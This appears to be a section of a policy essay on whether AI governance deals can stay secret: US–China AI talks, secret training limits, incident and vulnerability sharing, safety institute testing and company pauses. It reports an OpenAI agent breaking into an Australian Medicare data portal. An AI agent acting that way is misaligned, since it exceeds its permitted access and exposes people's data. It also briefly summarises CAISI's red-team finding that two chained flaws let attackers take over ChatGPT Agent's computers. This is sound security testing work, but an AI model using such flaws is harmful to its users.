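Secrecy can also make it impossible to settle who broke a promise. In June 2017 Saudi Arabia and three allies cut ties with Qatar, in part, they said, because it had broken its secret promises. Qatar replied that the Saudis and Emiratis had violated the spirit of the deal. Other governments could not check these claims against the text until CNN published the documents that July, more than three years after Qatar signed the first one.

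### What the United States and China have agreed

American and Chinese AI experts have already met in secret, and the press took about six months to find out. In January 2024 the *Financial Times* reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Chinese side included people from Tsinghua University and other state-backed institutions. A private mediation group had arranged the meetings, and the American, British and Chinese governments knew about them.

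The official U.S.-China talks on AI were public from the start. Biden and Xi agreed to launch them when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, according to a timeline from Fudan University, and the delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says the talks produced no joint statement, project or rules, although the Americans called the meeting "candid and constructive". Singer blames a mismatch between the delegations, since the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. In November 2024, Biden and Xi publicly affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

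Talks resumed under Trump. After he met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on keeping powerful models away from non-state actors (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). After the same summit, the US said China would buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year, but China had not confirmed this (Michigan Public, *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). One government's account is therefore weak evidence of what both agreed.

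In September the two governments' accounts matched much better. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments announcing the AI dialogue and the incident channel in almost the same words. The White House wrote that the two countries had "established" the dialogue and would next meet "by" November, while China's State Council wrote that they had agreed on establishing it and would meet "in" November.

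News reports disagree about whether this amounted to an agreement. Berkowitz calls it a pact, but *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) says the leaders finished without a formal AI agreement. Timing explains part of the difference, because Kelly and colleagues posted their article on 25 September, hours before the White House released its fact sheet. The two governments made matching public commitments on AI, but neither announcement mentions a signature. They did agree to sign a memorandum, but it was about preventing crises between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

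The details have come out slowly. On 8 October a reporter asked when the dialogue would meet and who would attend, and a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman told him to ask the responsible department (Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). By 17 November the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). A week later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as planned for that month.

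The military understanding is even less clear. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first wording would cover a strike on a single vehicle, but the second might not. Without a text, outsiders can't tell which version the leaders accepted, and the leaders may not know either.

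### A private channel between the two governments

Few people would need to know about a private channel for talks, perhaps 20 to 100, including interpreters and the officials who read the reports. The talks would leave little trace beyond travel and calendar entries. They would also need hardly any verification, because people who are only exchanging views haven't promised to do anything.

Exposure seems to do little harm to unofficial talks like these. The official Geneva meeting went ahead four months after the *Financial Times* revealed the unofficial ones. That is only one case, and the governments had already agreed to meet officially before the story appeared. Still, voters seem unlikely to be angry that scientists had discussed safety. The six months of secrecy are also weak evidence that such talks can be kept secret, since the participants had no strong reason to hide the meetings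 for longer.

Hiding the existence of an official channel would achieve very little. Washington and Moscow set up their 1963 hotline, a teleprinter link, through a public memorandum, and their leaders could still exchange messages privately. Junior officials are also less likely to wonder whether they are allowed to use a channel if it is public. Whether the other side answers matters more than whether the channel is secret. In February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Kelly and colleagues argue in their title that the United States and China need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis, and regular meetings would build that habit whether or not the minutes were public.

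Confidential messages can still cause trouble if they include concessions. If an American official used the channel to offer looser chip controls in return for safety promises, the conversation would become a secret agreement, with the usual risks of one. Singer thinks Washington should reject such a trade.

### A secret limit on training

A mutual limit on training is a poor candidate for secrecy. In the last section's example, 600 people knew about the agreement once inspections began. The limit would affect chip orders, building plans and launch dates, and each government would want constant evidence that the other was complying. Exposure would be especially awkward for a president who had told voters that slowing down helps China.

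The limit would also be difficult to extend to other countries. If their developers were only a few months behind, it would soon have to include them, but the parties couldn't invite another government to join without revealing the agreement to it.

A short secret limit is more plausible than a standing one. With 600 insiders and Grimes's highest estimated leak rate, the chance of exposure is about 7 per cent in six months but 52 per cent in five years. Two governments that feared an immediate disaster could therefore agree to a secret pause of a few months while they worked out a public treaty. They would have to rely mostly on spies and hurried inspections to check compliance. They would also need a plan for when the pause became public, including what each would tell its voters.

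I doubt that secrecy would be worth it even then.

### Sharing incidents and vulnerabilities

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Information Age* reported that the Australian government learned of this only in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November his government was considering tougher rules for AI.

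This incident shows that the victim most needs to be told, although it involved a company and not a secret agreement. For about three months, Australian officials could not check what else the agent had reached or warn anyone whose data it might have seen. Better monitoring would help if OpenAI was slow to notice the incident, and a duty to report would help if it was slow to tell them. In either case, a channel between the US and Chinese governments would not have informed Australian officials. An agreement to share information about incidents should therefore require a developer to tell the victim at once, even if the victim's government is not part of the agreement.

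Public disclosure can often wait. Security researchers commonly report a flaw to the software company privately and give the company a fixed time to repair it before they publish. Google's Project Zero team normally allows 90 days. The delay protects users from criminals who could exploit the unrepaired flaw, and the deadline stops the company from hiding the problem forever.

Secrets kept for such a short time rarely leak. If 50 people know about a flaw for 90 days, the chance that one of them exposes it is about 0.3 per cent at Grimes's highest leak rate. If the parties shared 100 such flaws a year, there would be a 26 per cent chance that at least one leaked early. An early leak would endanger the repair of that flaw but not the whole arrangement.

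Companies already share such information under an agreement whose existence is public. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced that its members had agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying new abilities. NASA has run a similar scheme for aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers need to know about the scheme to report their mistakes, but the reports are confidential, and NASA removes the names before publishing the lessons.

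Rival governments will find it harder to agree on what to report. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, lists some open questions in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The United States and China would have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to include and what happens if one side fails to report. They would first have to agree on what counts as a serious risk. Bessent has talked about rapid warnings of serious incidents (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)), but a warning that a model has escaped its developer's control also reveals to a rival how capable the model is.

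Each side has a reason to stay silent about an AI incident, and the other side may be unable to detect one that never leaves a company's computers. Verification would therefore be weak. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that experts see room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the two countries' rivalry and accusations of AI theft. A government might start by sharing warnings about flaws in widely used software, because these reveal little about its own models and the other side can confirm the flaws itself.

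### Testing by the American and British institutes

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tests models before companies release them. These arrangements are publicly known, but much of what happens in the tests is not disclosed.

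Making the agreements public while keeping the test details confidential works well. A few dozen people at a company and an institute might know the details of one test. They have good reasons to keep the questions from the developer, unrepaired flaws from criminals and an unreleased model's abilities from competitors. The test is itself a check, so it doesn't need a large inspection system around it. Since the agreements are already public, a leaked test result might embarrass a company but would not reveal that testing takes place.

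The institutes can also publish some findings later. In September 2025 OpenAI described how CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker could combine them to take control of the computers the agent was using, and CAISI's attack worked about half the time. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws within one business day. Readers could learn from the case without getting a usable attack.

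A public promise also lets outsiders notice when companies fail to keep it. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers backed government testing of their models before release. *Politico* reported the following April that several of them had still not given the British institute pre-release access. If the promise had been secret, a reporter would have had nothing to compare their behaviour with. Outsiders have roughly the same problem with the White House framework.

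A safety test may protect nobody if the institute finds a serious danger, the company releases the model anyway, and their agreement forbids the institute to tell anyone. But companies take part voluntarily, and some might withdraw if officials could publish whatever they liked. A reasonable compromise would let the institute warn a named minister or regulator immediately, and publish a summary of the danger, without trade secrets, after a fixed period.

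### A secret pause between companies

Two companies that secretly agree to stop developing stronger models may be breaking competition law, even if their only motive is safety. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement between rivals to hold back their products could easily be one. In serious cases, such as price-fixing, individuals risk up to ten years in prison. Prosecutors might not bring criminal charges over a sincere safety pause, but customers and competitors could still sue for three times their losses.

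American courts are unsympathetic to the argument that competition is dangerous. An engineers' society banned its members from competing on price because it feared that cheap engineering would produce unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the society, holding that defendants could not justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could argue that a pause differs from a ban on price competition, and courts do treat some joint safety standards more leniently. But no court seems to have ruled on an AI pause, so the companies' lawyers could offer little certainty.

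A European case is closer to an agreement about technology. Daimler, BMW and Volkswagen could clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but for more than five years they had an agreement not to compete by doing so. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the cartel. Partners in a secret AI pause would also be tempted to confess first.

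The number of insiders would be hard to limit. Executives, directors and lawyers might agree the pause, but the engineers waiting to start the next training run would want to know why they couldn't. With 100 insiders, the chance of exposure in six months is about 1 per cent at Grimes's highest rate and 33 per cent at the upper limit suggested by the cartel studies. The companies would also need to verify that their partner had stopped, and they would find it hard to hire independent auditors for an agreement they were hiding from regulators.

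An open agreement is more likely to be allowed under competition law. In a decision published in 2000, the European Commission let washing-machine manufacturers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because the benefits to consumers and the environment outweighed the loss of choice. The companies had notified the Commission of their plan. In the United States, companies can ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a proposed agreement, and the department normally publishes the request and its answer. The Defense Production Act offers a defence to companies that act under a voluntary agreement sponsored and supervised by the government, but officials have to announce the agreement in the Federal Register.

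A company can always pause on its own without breaking these laws. It can also support a public rule that makes its rivals pause. Companies that want a joint pause therefore gain very little by keeping it secret, and they lose their best legal defences.

### The five arrangements compared

The numbers of insiders are guesses. The last column lists what the parties could reasonably hide, even if they publish the rest.

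| Arrangement | Insiders | Traces | Does it need verification? | Would it survive exposure? | What could stay confidential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private US–China channel | 20 to 100 | Travel and meetings | Hardly | Probably | The conversations |
| Secret US–China limit on training | 600 or more | Chip orders, building plans, missing models | Yes, constantly | Doubtful | Inspection data; the limit itself for a few months at most |
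| Sharing incidents and vulnerabilities | About 50 for each warning | Few until a repair appears | Yes, but hidden incidents are hard to detect | Yes | Details of a flaw until its repair, but never from the victim |
| Testing by the US and UK institutes | Dozens for each model | Perhaps a delayed launch | Little, because the test is a check | Yes | Test questions, trade secrets and unrepaired flaws |
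| Secret pause between companies | 100 or more | Missing models, cancelled orders | Yes, but auditors would expose it | Almost certainly not | Trade secrets, if regulators know about the pause |
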